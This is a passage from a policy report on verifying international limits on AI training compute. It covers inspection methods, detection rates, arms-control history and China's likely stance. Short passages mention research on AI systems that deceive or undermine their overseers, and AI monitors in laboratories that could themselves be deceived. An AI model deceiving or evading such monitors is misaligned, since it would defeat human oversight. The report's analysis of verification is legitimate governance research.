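| Chip register, with inspectors counting on site | Chips missing from declared sites | Under 1 year | Number and location of chips |
| Slow connections between small groups of chips | Large training runs at declared sites | Under 1 year | Layout of the network |
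| Power and network readings, compared with an inspected baseline | Changes in the kind of work | Under 2 years | Code, while inspectors set the baseline |
| Re-running samples of declared work | False accounts of training | 1 to 5 years | Code and models, inside a jointly trusted data centre |
| Signals that locate chips | Chips that have moved | 2 to 4 years | Approximate location |
| Secure devices attached to chips | Forbidden work on those chips | 2 to 5 years | Little, unless someone compromises the device |
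| Interviews and whistleblower schemes | Any violation that staff know about | Under 1 year | Depends on the questions |
| Satellite images | Large new data centres and chip factories | Under 1 year | Outside of buildings |

Counting chips is the most mature of these methods. Owners would register their chips, inspectors would check random samples, and cameras would show whether anyone moved the chips between visits. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) judges that governments could already use on-site inspection, but notes that it is labour-intensive and cannot by itself provide continuous monitoring.

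Inspectors can confirm that the chips are present by counting them, but they also need to know what the chips are running. They could read the code, which needs no new technology but would expose some of a country's most valuable secrets.

A less intrusive method is to slow the connections between groups of chips. A large training run needs fast connections throughout the cluster, whereas a model that answers questions in text needs little communication between groups. Inspectors could therefore have operators divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast connections only within each group. At the speed in the worked example, one group would take about seven and a half months to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and about 62 years to reach 10²⁶.

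Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods if governments need an agreement soon, because it uses existing equipment and inspectors never have to see the code. Its main weakness is that researchers are getting better at training models over slow connections. The method would also hamper some permitted services, such as those that handle images or video.

Inspectors would learn much more by re-running random parts of the training and checking the results against detailed records kept by the operator. In principle, they would find out only whether the records were true. But someone would first have to build a data centre that both governments trusted to hold their most sensitive code and models.

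Developers might also split a large run into pieces that each stay under the limit. Seferis and Fist's *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* concludes that inspectors could probably detect this, using information that cloud companies can collect. This is encouraging for domestic regulation, but less so for an agreement between rivals, because a cloud company might be helping its own government cheat.

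### Finding undeclared chips

Even thorough inspection of declared sites is useless if a country has enough chips elsewhere to break the limit. Satellite images help with the largest sites, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends them as an independent check on what companies say they are building. But Epoch AI, which maps American data centres from images and public records, says it can miss those below 100 MW, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. The 45 MW site in the worked example is well below that size. If researchers can miss such a site in the United States, where companies publish permits and reporters ask questions, they could also miss one that a government was trying to hide.

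Scher and Thiergart therefore prefer tracking chips from the factory to searching for buildings. This should work well for new chips, but millions already exist that nobody has tracked centrally. The difference between Epoch AI's low and high estimates of the chips smuggled into China is alone enough for about 40 simultaneous runs of 10²⁶ FLOP. Anyone building a register would first have to establish how many smuggled chips there are. China might be more willing to declare them if the United States promised not to punish the companies that held them.

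### Devices in and around the chips

Chips could also record their own activity. Many already have features that prevent unapproved software from starting or keep data secret while processing it. Baker and colleagues would use stronger versions to have each chip produce a signed record of what it had done. This could give inspectors more exact evidence than any other method while revealing little else. The UK AI Security Institute has already used such features in a pilot with Anthropic to test a model confidentially.

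The features would have to withstand a government with physical control of the chips, but their record against much weaker opponents is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke a certified Intel security component. Manufacturers often cannot repair hardware flaws after sale, and Baker and colleagues calculate that replacing four million H100s would cost $120 billion.

Attaching separate devices to the chips, such as power meters or recorders that log the data passing between chips, would be easier than modifying the chips themselves. Both governments could examine a simple device much more thoroughly than a whole AI chip. They would still have to make sure the devices were not tools for spying or sabotage, and they might need millions of them.

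Researchers have made some progress. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to monitor the link between a data centre and the outside world without both sides having to trust the same processor. The method provides raw evidence of how an operator uses its chips, but does not address undeclared data centres. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), from the University of Oxford, judges that governments could verify rules for data centres within a few years with serious effort. It rates the prospects for verifying rules on AI inside weapons as much worse, which is relevant to the understanding Trump and Xi reached in Shenzhen.

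So far nobody has made that effort. IFP reported in August 2026 that no verification technology was mature and that, on an optimistic count, barely 50 people worldwide were working on it. The estimates of one to five years assume that somebody is doing the work, so the time still needed has not fallen by two years just because two years have passed.

IFP thinks that governments would need large-scale inspections or data centre shutdowns to make an agreement reliable today. Without better tools, an agreement to slow down could become an agreement to stop, because inspectors can more easily confirm that a data centre has no power than that it is training models slowly.

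IFP proposes a contest to find out which tools work. Teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and win prizes for breaking the rules undetected or for proving that another team had broken them. Most of these tools exist only as designs, so governments should want such a contest before relying on any of them.

### What staff and spies can reveal

Even a secret project needs staff, and any of them might report a violation. A whistleblower scheme needs no new technology and could reveal every kind of violation, including tampering with the inspectors' equipment. Governments could encourage reports with rewards, anonymity and a promise of asylum for the whistleblower's family. Inspectors could also interview staff, using questions both governments had agreed on beforehand to protect unrelated secrets.

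A violation is much more likely to be reported if many people work on the project. OpenAI listed 85 core contributors to GPT-4, according to Baker and colleagues. If each had an independent 2% chance of reporting a violation, the chance that at least one would do so is 82%. With only ten people, it falls to 18%. Neither figure is a forecast, since a government could choose loyal staff and watch them closely. Automating AI research would make violations much harder for inspectors to detect, because a laboratory that replaces most of its researchers with AI has far fewer people who might expose it. Some would remain, such as the workers who build and maintain its data centres.

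Intelligence agencies can monitor another country without its consent. They can look for unexplained chip purchases, intercept messages and recruit informants. IFP expects them to play a large part in verifying any agreement made before verification technology improves. But a government often cannot publish its evidence without exposing its source, so it may be certain of a violation and still fail to convince anyone else.

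### Limits on research

Inspectors can't count ideas the way they count chips. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026), by one of MIRI's treaty drafters, examines 28 ways to check limits on research itself.

Some research needs very little equipment. Scher cites a study by Barnett, which found that researchers developed about half of the improvements behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find all clusters this small. MIRI's draft would not require finding them, since it allows anyone to keep up to 16 H100s unmonitored.

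But an idea that works on eight chips often fails on thousands. Researchers have to test it on a larger scale to learn whether it works there, and they have to train a large model to benefit from it. Scher would therefore have inspectors check training on monitored clusters for unfamiliar methods. This would stop a secret group from using the largest data centres to exploit its findings, though it would not uncover the original research.

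For laboratories that inspectors already know about, Scher favours automated checks. One AI system would read the laboratory's code, while other AI systems would review what its models were doing and refer only suspicious cases to a person. This could protect most of the laboratory's secrets. The inspectors would have to be sure that the system saw all the code and that nobody had deceived it, and no one has shown how to guarantee either against a determined government.

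Scher would rely mainly on whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to find secret projects. Governments could quickly start using both, along with interviews and signed statements from several employees that no forbidden work is under way. The statements would be cheap but would do little to stop a skilled violator. More intrusive options include software that monitors researchers' computers and lie detectors, whose reliability scientists have not established. Scher warns that governments could misuse such powers to suppress dissent or legitimate research.

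Limits might be useful even if inspectors missed a good deal. Scher guesses that making the research illegal would cut the effort devoted to it to 1–10% of its earlier level, because most companies and investors obey the law. At the present rate of improvement, the computation needed for a given ability falls a hundredfold in about four years. If progress were proportional to effort, the same fall would take about 42 years at 10% of the effort. Progress would probably slow by less than that, since researchers tend to pursue the best ideas first. But even an imperfect ban could considerably extend the life of a compute ceiling.

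AI systems that do research could undo much of this benefit. A state can copy a capable model, run it on chips that inspectors have not found, and have it work on forbidden ideas without hiring anyone. For this reason, Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem. In declared laboratories, though, inspectors could monitor AI systems more closely than would be acceptable with people. If governments want limits on research, they have a strong reason to agree on them before AI can do most of the work alone. Scher is uncertain how easy such limits would be to verify.

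### Embedded evaluators as a model

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI began to let outsiders examine their work from inside the companies. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that Anthropic had started giving a team from METR access like that of its employees. METR will publish its risk assessments. Anthropic cannot veto them but can require narrow redactions.

In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research, which studies whether AI systems deceive or undermine the people who control them. According to its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI examining how models behave during training, testing and internal use. OpenAI limits what they can see, but they are allowed to publicly explain the conditions and limitations of their work. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,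 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the arrangement but points out that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September.

These evaluators can examine things that can't be learned from counting chips. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that a check of the finished model could not have caught the problem behind the attack on Hugging Face. A resident team can also see how a company monitors its agents and whether it acts on warnings. The practice has a precedent in nuclear power, where the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept full-time inspectors at every US plant since 1978.

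Ensuring that evaluators are independent is much harder. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, asks that evaluators control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends continuous assessments, detailed reports at least every quarter, and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Apollo's four-month pilot is a reasonable start, but it is not continuous, so a company could pass the assessment and change its practices after it ends.

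Inspection between states would be harder in other ways. Anthropic invited METR and chose what METR would see, and METR does not have to search for hidden Anthropic laboratories. The Chinese government might let inspectors into one laboratory while hiding a project elsewhere, and the hosts would suspect the inspectors of stealing technology for the United States. American companies would suspect Chinese inspectors of doing the same for China.

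Governments could reduce that suspicion by using a neutral organisation, but Baker and colleagues note that it might take longer to set up and would lack a major power's intelligence services. They suggest a compromise in which a national inspection office hires foreign citizens to conduct interviews. Countries could also let inspectors see sensitive material only on computers inside the laboratory, and check what the inspectors take out.

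The current pilots can still inform a treaty by showing how much of a laboratory's work a small team can follow, which records it needs, and whether it can report a problem without leaking secrets. As a harder test, the companies could secretly stage a harmless breach of an agreed rule and see whether the evaluators notice. If six experts with a cooperative host missed it, two rival governments would have little reason to trust a similar team.

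### How much detection is enough

To deter a government from cheating, inspectors only have to make its expected loss greater than its expected gain. If it would gain *G* from an undetected violation and lose *C* if caught, this happens once the chance of getting caught exceeds *G*/(*G* + *C*). That threshold is 50% when the gain and loss are equal, and 80% when the gain is four times the loss.

A government may still cheat because it misjudges the odds of being caught or believes it has no choice. If one successful violation could be catastrophic, inspections also have to catch these attempts, and the required detection rate then depends heavily on how long the agreement lasts. The next table assumes, for illustration, a 5% chance each year that some country tries to cheat despite the inspections.

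| Chance of catching an attempt in time | Chance of a successful violation within 2 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5% | 40% |
| 90% | 1% | 10% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1% |

A two-year slowdown could rely on inspections that would be unacceptable in a 20-year halt. Combining methods can improve detection. Three independent methods that each have a 50% chance of catching a violation would together have an 88% chance. In practice they would not be fully independent, because a government that hides a data centre well enough to fool satellites will probably also choose staff who are unlikely to report it.

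Inspectors also have to catch a violation early enough for governments to respond. Suppose governments need 30 days to confirm a finding, consult each other and act. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP on 32,000 chips takes 90 days, so inspectors have 60 days to detect it. If checks are independent, two monthly checks with a 50% chance each of detecting the run would catch it 75% of the time, and eight weekly checks with a 25% chance each would catch it 90% of the time. With 100,000 chips, the run would take 29 days and could finish before governments responded. The largest data centres therefore need constant monitoring, even if occasional visits are thorough.

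More frequent checks also produce more false alarms. If inspectors check 100 sites each month and wrongly suspect 2% of them each time, they will raise 24 false alarms a year. A treaty that answered every alarm with sanctions, or with the attacks that MIRI's draft permits as a last resort, would be more dangerous than many of the violations it was meant to prevent. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors first ask for an explanation, then investigate more closely, and if necessary demand that the operator temporarily switch off the suspect chips. Switching them off is especially useful because the run makes no progress while inspectors work.

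A detection rate of 75 to 90% with a month's warning would probably be enough for a two-year ceiling at 10²⁶ FLOP, if both governments also expected a severe response to cheating. Resident inspectors, chip counts and limits on connections might achieve that rate at declared data centres fairly soon. Undeclared chips are the larger uncertainty, especially in the first years, before a register covers the chips already in circulation. A 20-year halt at 10²⁴ FLOP would need a detection rate closer to 99%, and no existing method comes near that for a hidden cluster of 320 chips.

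## What past arms control suggests

Reliable inspection methods are of little use if governments will not let inspectors in. Governments have often refused, frequently to protect secrets unrelated to the weapons under discussion, which helps explain why they have rarely agreed to limit arms. This record suggests that the United States and China would find it easier to cap the largest training runs than to restrict how their armed forces use AI.

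### Enough inspection, but not too much

Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, argue that the fear of cheating explains less about arms races than people usually think, because a country can prove that it is complying by letting its rival inspect it. But the rival also sees other things during an inspection, so inspectors who check a base for forbidden missiles may also learn how to attack it.

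An agreement therefore needs enough inspection to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would do better by exploiting what it learns than by keeping the agreement. Suppose, for illustration, that deterring cheating requires a 60% chance of detection, and that an attack would bring the inspecting country losses of 10 and gains proportional to the chance of detection, reaching 12 when inspectors see everything. An attack would then be worthwhile only if the chance of detection were above 83%, so any level of inspection between 60% and 83% would work. If the maximum gain were 20, an attack would be worthwhile above 50%, and any inspection sufficient to deter cheating would also make an attack worthwhile.

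In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspectors could learn whether a country was complying and nothing else, an agreement would always be possible, however tempting it was to cheat. A country that saw cheating the moment it began could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so it would lose nothing by signing. This is a strong argument for developing inspection devices that reveal violations and little else. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results still hold when both countries can arm. But they assume that both lose by racing and can bargain over how to share what they save by not racing, and a government that expects to win outright has less reason to bargain.

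Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but kept obstructing inspectors, mostly at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office responsible for his personal security. Saddam had reason to worry, because the CIA had penetrated earlier inspection teams while the United States was trying to have him overthrown. Senior American officials took the obstruction as evidence that he was hiding weapons. If China refuses to open a data centre, the United States will not be able to tell from the refusal alone whether China is hiding a forbidden training run or protecting something else.

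### Where frontier AI falls

Some technologies make this problem much worse than others. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) compares them on two scales: how easily an observer can tell military uses from civilian ones, and how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. Inspectors have to look more closely when the uses look alike, and a close look reveals more unrelated secrets when the technology is widely used. The study covers 24 weapons technologies, counted as 29 cases because some changed position on these scales over time.

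| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | 2 cases, including long-range missiles since 1970: best prospects for agreement | 16 cases, including warships and aircraft: agreement possible with limited inspection or none |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | 6 cases, including nuclear material: agreement possible with intrusive inspection | 5 cases, including drones, cyber weapons and modern biotechnology: almost no agreements |

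Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right of this table the "dead zone" and expect AI to fall there. The same software can serve military and civilian purposes, so an inspector would have to look inside it. But armies and companies will use AI for so many things that this could expose much else, whereas inspectors at a nuclear power station learn little about a country's armed forces. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), Vaynman and Volpe add that an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency would not work for this reason.

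Coe and Vaynman's conclusion about AI is an extrapolation, because their study left out technologies that only improve other weapons, and they largely describe AI as one of these. Their conclusion is also mainly about military uses. A ceiling on training runs is easier to check than limits on those uses, because it applies to civilian and military runs alike and inspectors do not have to tell them apart. Coe and Vaynman note in a footnote that the great powers of the 1930s could have made limits on tanks and trucks easier to check by banning all motor vehicles, but only by giving up the vehicles' civilian value. A compute ceiling would also give up some civilian value to make checking easier, but less of it, since people could keep their existing AI services, although the loss would grow as the ceiling fell.

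Inspections could still expose secrets. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) places large training clusters between missiles and biotechnology, because they are physical installations but the same cluster may serve customers, intelligence agencies and the armed forces. An inspector measuring a cluster's work could learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips. Better AI might not help, because software that can spot a forbidden run in a set of power readings can also work out a laboratory's schedule from them. The host then has reason to hand over less data, which leaves the inspectors less certain and leads them to ask for more.

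Governments can sometimes move a technology out of the dead zone or keep it from falling in. In the early 1960s, the Soviet Union launched its missiles and space rockets from similar pads. By the 1970s its missiles were in buried silos, and American analysts could easily tell them from space rockets. Washington and Beijing could likewise require companies to carry out their largest training runs in data centres that do no military or intelligence work, so that inspections would expose fewer other secrets. Satellites moved toward the dead zone during the 1970s, becoming both more widely used and harder to tell from weapons, and three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed between 1978 and 1989. AI may do the same if companies learn to spread large training runs across many ordinary data centres.

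A ceiling on very large training runs is therefore near the edge of the dead zone, while rules on military uses are well inside it. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that leading states and companies form a "cartel" that makes military AI recognisable, for example by requiring separate hardware. This could help prevent some misunderstandings between armies, but it would not limit model capabilities.

### Four agreements

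The Washington Naval Treaty worked without inspectors because battleships are hard to hide. According to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online, US Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes proposed that the powers build no capital ships (battleships and battle cruisers) for ten years, scrap those under construction, and fix American, British and Japanese tonnage in the ratio 10:10:6. The treaty of 6 February 1922 allowed the United States and Britain roughly 500,000 tons each and Japan about 300,000. The powers could check most of this through spies and newspapers. Britain's Admiralty thought there could be "no real doubt as to the facts" about the number of ships or the size of their guns.

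But the treaty did not limit the number of cruisers, destroyers and submarines, as the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty* notes, and the rivalry moved to those. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to limit them, and the powers agreed to do so only in London in 1930. A ceiling on training runs would similarly lead developers to put more effort into whatever it left out, such as models that reason for longer before they answer. Daley points out that these models can gain new abilities without a new training run.

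The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 banned a whole class of weapons but had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then expanded its secret programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Russia did not admit the truth until 1992. Equipment that brews beer or makes vaccines can also grow biological agents, so the plants were hard to identify from outside. Negotiators later tried to add inspections but failed, partly because of disputes over commercial secrets. The United States had already given up its own biological weapons in 1969, without relying on a Soviet promise, but the convention gave it little protection. Limits on AI research would be closer to this case than to limits on battleships, because forbidden research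 is also hard to identify from outside.

The **Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty** of 1987 shows how much the design of inspections can matter. It banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km, many of which travelled on mobile launchers that satellites could lose track of at night. In the first talks, from 1980 to 1983, the United States demanded inspections at any time and place. The Soviet Union refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept them either. When talks resumed in 1985, the Americans proposed access to a single production plant, with a sensor that would show whether a missile leaving it was banned without revealing the details of permitted ones. Either side could still have hidden some violations, but both governments thought they could accept that risk.

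By 1991 the United States and the Soviet Union had destroyed 2,692 missiles under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. Inspections ended in 2001, as the treaty provided, but its limits remained. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, and in 2019 the United States left the treaty. Inspectors might not have found the missile even if they had stayed, because it could have come from a site they had no right to visit. An AI agreement would need a way to inspect suspected undeclared sites, and its inspections should last as long as its limits.

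The **ABM Treaty and the SALT I agreement**, both signed in May 1972, limited two rivals of nearly equal strength. The ABM Treaty allowed each superpower two sites with up to 100 interceptors each to shoot down incoming missiles, and a 1974 protocol cut this to one site. SALT I froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. It left the Soviet Union with about 1,600 land-based launchers and the United States with 1,054, but the Americans had more bombers and warheads. A missile freeze proposed in 1964 had failed because the Soviet Union refused the inspections the United States wanted. Coe and Vaynman credit the later success to better satellites, while Vaynman and Volpe give more weight to the growing difference between missiles and space rockets. In both accounts, each government could check the limits from outside the other's territory, but there is no comparable way to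 see what the chips in a data centre are doing.

### Whether rivals sign only as equals

Vaynman and Volpe note that many scholars consider rough equality essential to arms control, and they think this may be right. The 1972 agreements fit this view, but the naval treaty does not. Japan accepted a limit of 60% of the American tonnage even though each navy saw the other as its most likely enemy. Katō Tomosaburō, who led the Japanese delegation, recognised that the United States would have to shrink its fleet in return, according to the National WWII Museum's *The Washington Naval Conference of 1921-22*. If a country's rival can outbuild it, the country may be safer accepting a fixed disadvantage than letting the gap grow.

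The nuclear test ban of 1963 is another exception, since the United States then had several times as many warheads as the Soviet Union. Under the INF Treaty, the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States.

Both countries in an arms control agreement seem to need a position they can accept. Japan could still hope to defend its waters with a smaller fleet, and the Soviet Union could still retaliate with fewer warheads. Daley warns that the country behind in AI may have no such security if even a small lead could become a lasting monopoly. Equality therefore matters most to people who expect superintelligence to be decisive. An unequal agreement is more plausible if AI progress stays gradual.

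Unequal terms may also be less durable. Many Japanese nationalists resented the naval ratio, and Japan abandoned the limits in the mid-1930s. But Japanese politics had changed so much by then that equal terms might not have survived either.

A government can seek an advantage and still make a useful agreement. In *The Purposes of Arms Control*, Maurer (2018) writes that states negotiate for disarmament, stability or advantage, and finds that the Nixon administration pursued several of these at once in the ABM Treaty. Dodge and Hochberg argue that China would join an AI agreement only for comparative advantage, which is a fairly normal motive for arms control. The United States would need to ask whether the terms also served its own interests.

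### Whether cheating makes a treaty worthless

Dodge and Hochberg expect China to cheat, and their first historical example is Germany, which broke the Treaty of Versailles. The other parties knew but did not impose consequences that stopped it, and Dodge and Hochberg conclude that those countries lacked the will to enforce the treaty. Coe and Vaynman's account of the inspections supports this conclusion. Britain and France both thought that intrusive Allied supervision worked while it lasted, and the British worried about losing track of German forces as it wound down in the 1920s. The Allies failed mainly in how they responded to violations, which better inspection technology would not have fixed.

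In August the National Institute for Public Policy (2026), which also published Dodge and Hochberg's paper, made the related argument that Washington tends to observe agreements long after its opponents have stopped, because it wants to protect the negotiating process. The history of the INF Treaty partly supports this. The United States publicly accused Russia of violating the treaty five years before withdrawing from it, and could not deploy the banned missiles in the meantime.

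But the Soviet Union had destroyed 1,846 missiles under the INF Treaty, and Russia's later violation did not bring them back. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* says that the treaty and other abandoned agreements stabilised the competition and made it more predictable. Some cheating can also be reversed. In 1989 the Soviet Union admitted that a radar near Krasnoyarsk broke the ABM Treaty, and it agreed to dismantle it.

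The harm from cheating depends on what a violation can achieve before the other side responds. A few hundred extra tons on a battleship hardly mattered, but a secret biological weapons programme defeated the purpose of the ban. Coe and Vaynman similarly argue that a limit of 100 nuclear weapons needs less monitoring than a limit of zero, because a few hidden bombs change the balance much more when nobody else has any.

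Some arms control treaties survived a degree of cheating. That record supports a modest slowdown in AI development more than a long halt just short of superintelligence. It offers little reassurance about such a halt, because a single hidden training run at that stage might have irreversible effects.

### How long an agreement takes

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published in June 2026, said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing frontier AI. The company did not consider this impossible in principle and cited the INF Treaty as evidence that countries can verify limits on complex technologies. But it added that such systems "took decades to build both the infrastructure and the trust" and that "We don't have that long."

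In an article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Goldstein (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*, lists four obstacles that he says Anthropic acknowledged:

- Arms control has taken decades to build.
- Developers can hide training runs more easily than armies can hide missile silos, and whoever carries on while others pause could take the lead.
- Verification would have to cover every serious developer in the world.
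- A pause would need the cooperation of the companies that design and make chips.

The last of these is more Goldstein's point than Anthropic's. He quotes Anthropic's sentence about computing power setting the pace of progress, but that sentence comes from its description of AI that improves itself, not its discussion of a pause. He is still right that a pause would be hard to enforce without control of the chip supply.

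Goldstein adds China as a fifth obstacle, perhaps the greatest, and notes that Anthropic's discussion never mentions it. He thinks a global pause cannot happen without China, which he considers unlikely to agree. Engineers may eventually make inspections faster and less intrusive, but that alone would not make the US or Chinese government want a limit.

Some verification systems have taken decades to develop. An international group of scientists spent about 20 years developing and testing methods for the 1996 treaty banning all nuclear tests, which has still not entered into force. The INF Treaty was signed only seven years after talks opened, but its negotiators could draw on much earlier work.

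Supporters of limits can reply that governments have sometimes moved much faster, especially when they shared a fear. The Washington conference took less than three months. After the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a hotline within eight months and signed a partial nuclear test ban within ten. An alarming AI accident might create similar urgency.

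Fear of nuclear war may have helped the United States and the Soviet Union quickly finish a test ban they had been discussing since 1958, but it did not make them accept intrusive inspections. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground tests, while Washington wanted seven. Even after coming close to nuclear war, they could not settle this and their other differences, so they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, and let underground testing continue.

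Smaller scares may do even less to make governments open to arms control. Weisiger, in *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations*, doubts that Cold War false alarms caused by technical failures or human error had much of this effect. The attack on Hugging Face was an accident that did little lasting harm, so it probably has more in common with those false alarms than with the Cuban missile crisis.

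According to New Books Network, Jane Vaynman's 2026 book *Enemies in Agreement* argues that the uncertainty created by new leaders or social unrest can also make arms control possible. The INF Treaty is a plausible example. Mikhail Gorbachev came to power in March 1985 and signed it in December 1987. By then, Soviet leaders had decided that their generals objected to inspection more to hide waste and incompetence than to protect the country.

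Governments cannot control when a crisis or a new leader will arrive, but they can prepare for one. Daley recommends that laboratories, chipmakers and independent scientists start testing what inspection tools can detect and what confidential information they leak, in short rounds and before governments commit to negotiating positions. If a serious accident then made both governments willing to sign, they could choose from methods they had already tried. Without that work, they would probably have to settle for either limits they could check from outside, such as a freeze on building very large data centres, or a promise that neither could verify.

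## Whether Beijing would accept limits

China's government has called for international rules on AI for several years, but its main proposals would not stop anyone from training a more powerful model. Before Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in September 2026, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) called a sweeping agreement to slow AI unlikely but described an opening for narrower cooperation. *AI Safety* (Lewis, Rostoum and colleagues, 2026) predicted little agreement of any kind. The summit produced only a dialogue and an incident channel. But Washington has not publicly offered Beijing a limit, so it is not known how Beijing would respond to one.

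### What Chinese officials ask for

Xi gave his fullest recent statement on AI safety on 17 July, in his keynote speech to the World AI Conference (2026) in Shanghai. He called for laws, technical monitoring, risk warnings and emergency response systems to keep AI under human control at all times. The faster the technology advances, he said, the more promptly governments must improve their safeguards against losing control of it. He spoke a few days before OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, so he was not reacting to it.

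Most of the speech was about spreading AI. Xi encouraged open-source development and the use of AI in every industry, and promised developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. He also announced that the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had proposed a year earlier, now existed in Shanghai. He said China wants AI to be like a fine horse that runs both fast and steadily. He did not propose a ceiling on compute or capability.

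Xi also attacked American policy in the part of the speech on safety. He urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI (Xinhua's translation, in *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026). China's Commerce Ministry used the same Chinese phrase on 17 November to condemn the new American rule on rented chips. The ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and betraying an understanding between the two presidents, and threatened countermeasures if the United States persisted.

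Xi was more conciliatory at the White House on 24 September. He said the two countries had "the capability and responsibility" to keep AI under human control (Xinhua's *Full text: Xi's remarks at arrival ceremony at the White House*, 2026). In the Chinese text, he said that competition should be a race in which each side chases the other, not a fight that one side must lose. In the talks that followed, he told Trump they should combine their strengths in AI "rather than guarding against each other" (Xinhua's *Xi calls for translating new vision of China-U.S. relationship into action*, 2026).

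Each government can pursue human control in its own way, and the goal does not oblige anyone to slow down. China's domestic rules leave developers similar freedom. China added AI governance duties to its Cybersecurity Law from January 2026, according to the newsletter techieray. But its 2023 measures on generative AI cover only services offered to the public in China, so they would not apply to a model that a company used only internally to design the next one.

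### Three readings of Beijing's aims

Some Americans think China wants common limits on AI so that it can catch up. A former State Department arms control expert wrote for the Council on Foreign Relations before the May summit that Beijing had long sought a dialogue on AI safety but had little willingness to make and keep robust commitments. The Foreign Ministry's cool response to the September calls for a slowdown counts against the view that China wants limits to catch up. So far Beijing has asked for access to technology, which would also help it catch up but wouldn't slow anyone down.

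Another possibility is that China's leaders care more about applying AI than about building superintelligence. Chan points out that robots and other physical uses of AI are a key target for a new $138 billion national venture capital fund. The decision to leave around 600,000 advanced H200 chips in Hong Kong is better evidence, because it involved a real sacrifice. A government that expected superintelligence to decide everything within two or three years would hardly have made that decision, but one that expected a long race and wanted its own chip industry for it might have. The decision therefore shows patience more clearly than a lack of ambition, especially since the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to overcome American controls, and DeepSeek and Alibaba both talk about achieving artificial general intelligence.

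China's leaders may also fear losing control of AI. Xi has raised the subject repeatedly, and some of his government's advisers seem sincere about it. An interviewee told The Wire China about a dinner at which a university president, part of an expert group advising one of China's annual political meetings, appeared to take safety seriously. The same interviewee did not consider a deal a "slam dunk" and saw a race dynamic on both sides. Speeches and dinner conversations are weak evidence, though, because they don't commit Beijing to anything. It would be stronger evidence if Beijing restricted what its own laboratories do with unreleased models, or promptly reported a serious Chinese accident.

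All three motives probably exist somewhere in the Chinese government, but they would lead it to respond differently to particular offers.

| Test | Mainly wants to catch up | Mainly wants to apply AI | Mainly fears losing control |
|---|---|---|---|
| A common ceiling at the current American level | Accepts, at least until it draws level | Accepts if ordinary products are exempt | Accepts |
| An equal slowdown that preserves the gap | Refuses | Accepts if it costs little | Accepts if inspectors can check it |
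| Rules for unreleased Chinese models, without any deal | Adopts none | Adopts few | Adopts strict ones |

Washington would learn almost nothing about Beijing's motives by offering a common ceiling, since Beijing could accept one for several different reasons. Offering an equal slowdown is a better test, but a refusal would still be ambiguous, because a government that feared losing control might refuse if it expected American companies to cheat.

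### Freezing positions or allowing parity

People use "freeze" for two different agreements. In one, both countries stop where they are. In the other, both accept the same ceiling, and the follower can keep advancing until it gets there. If the United States is ahead by six months of normal progress, the first agreement would preserve that lead and the second would let China close it.

| Terms | United States | China | Gap after a year, in months of normal progress |
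|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze at present positions | Stops | Stops | 6 |
| Common ceiling at the American level | Stops | Normal pace up to the ceiling | 0 |
| Equal slowdown | Half pace | Half pace | 6 |
| Staggered slowdown | Half pace | Three-quarters pace | 3 |

Equal limits therefore do not always mean giving up the lead. If both countries slowed to half pace, China would need 12 months instead of six to reach the current American position, so the lead in time would double. Even under a common ceiling, the United States would lose only its lead in models. It would still have several times China's compute, which it could use to run those models or to resume training if the agreement failed. Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people who expect an American slowdown to let China win misread Beijing's capabilities. The title refers to the Soviet missile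 lead that Americans feared in the late 1950s, which turned out not to exist.

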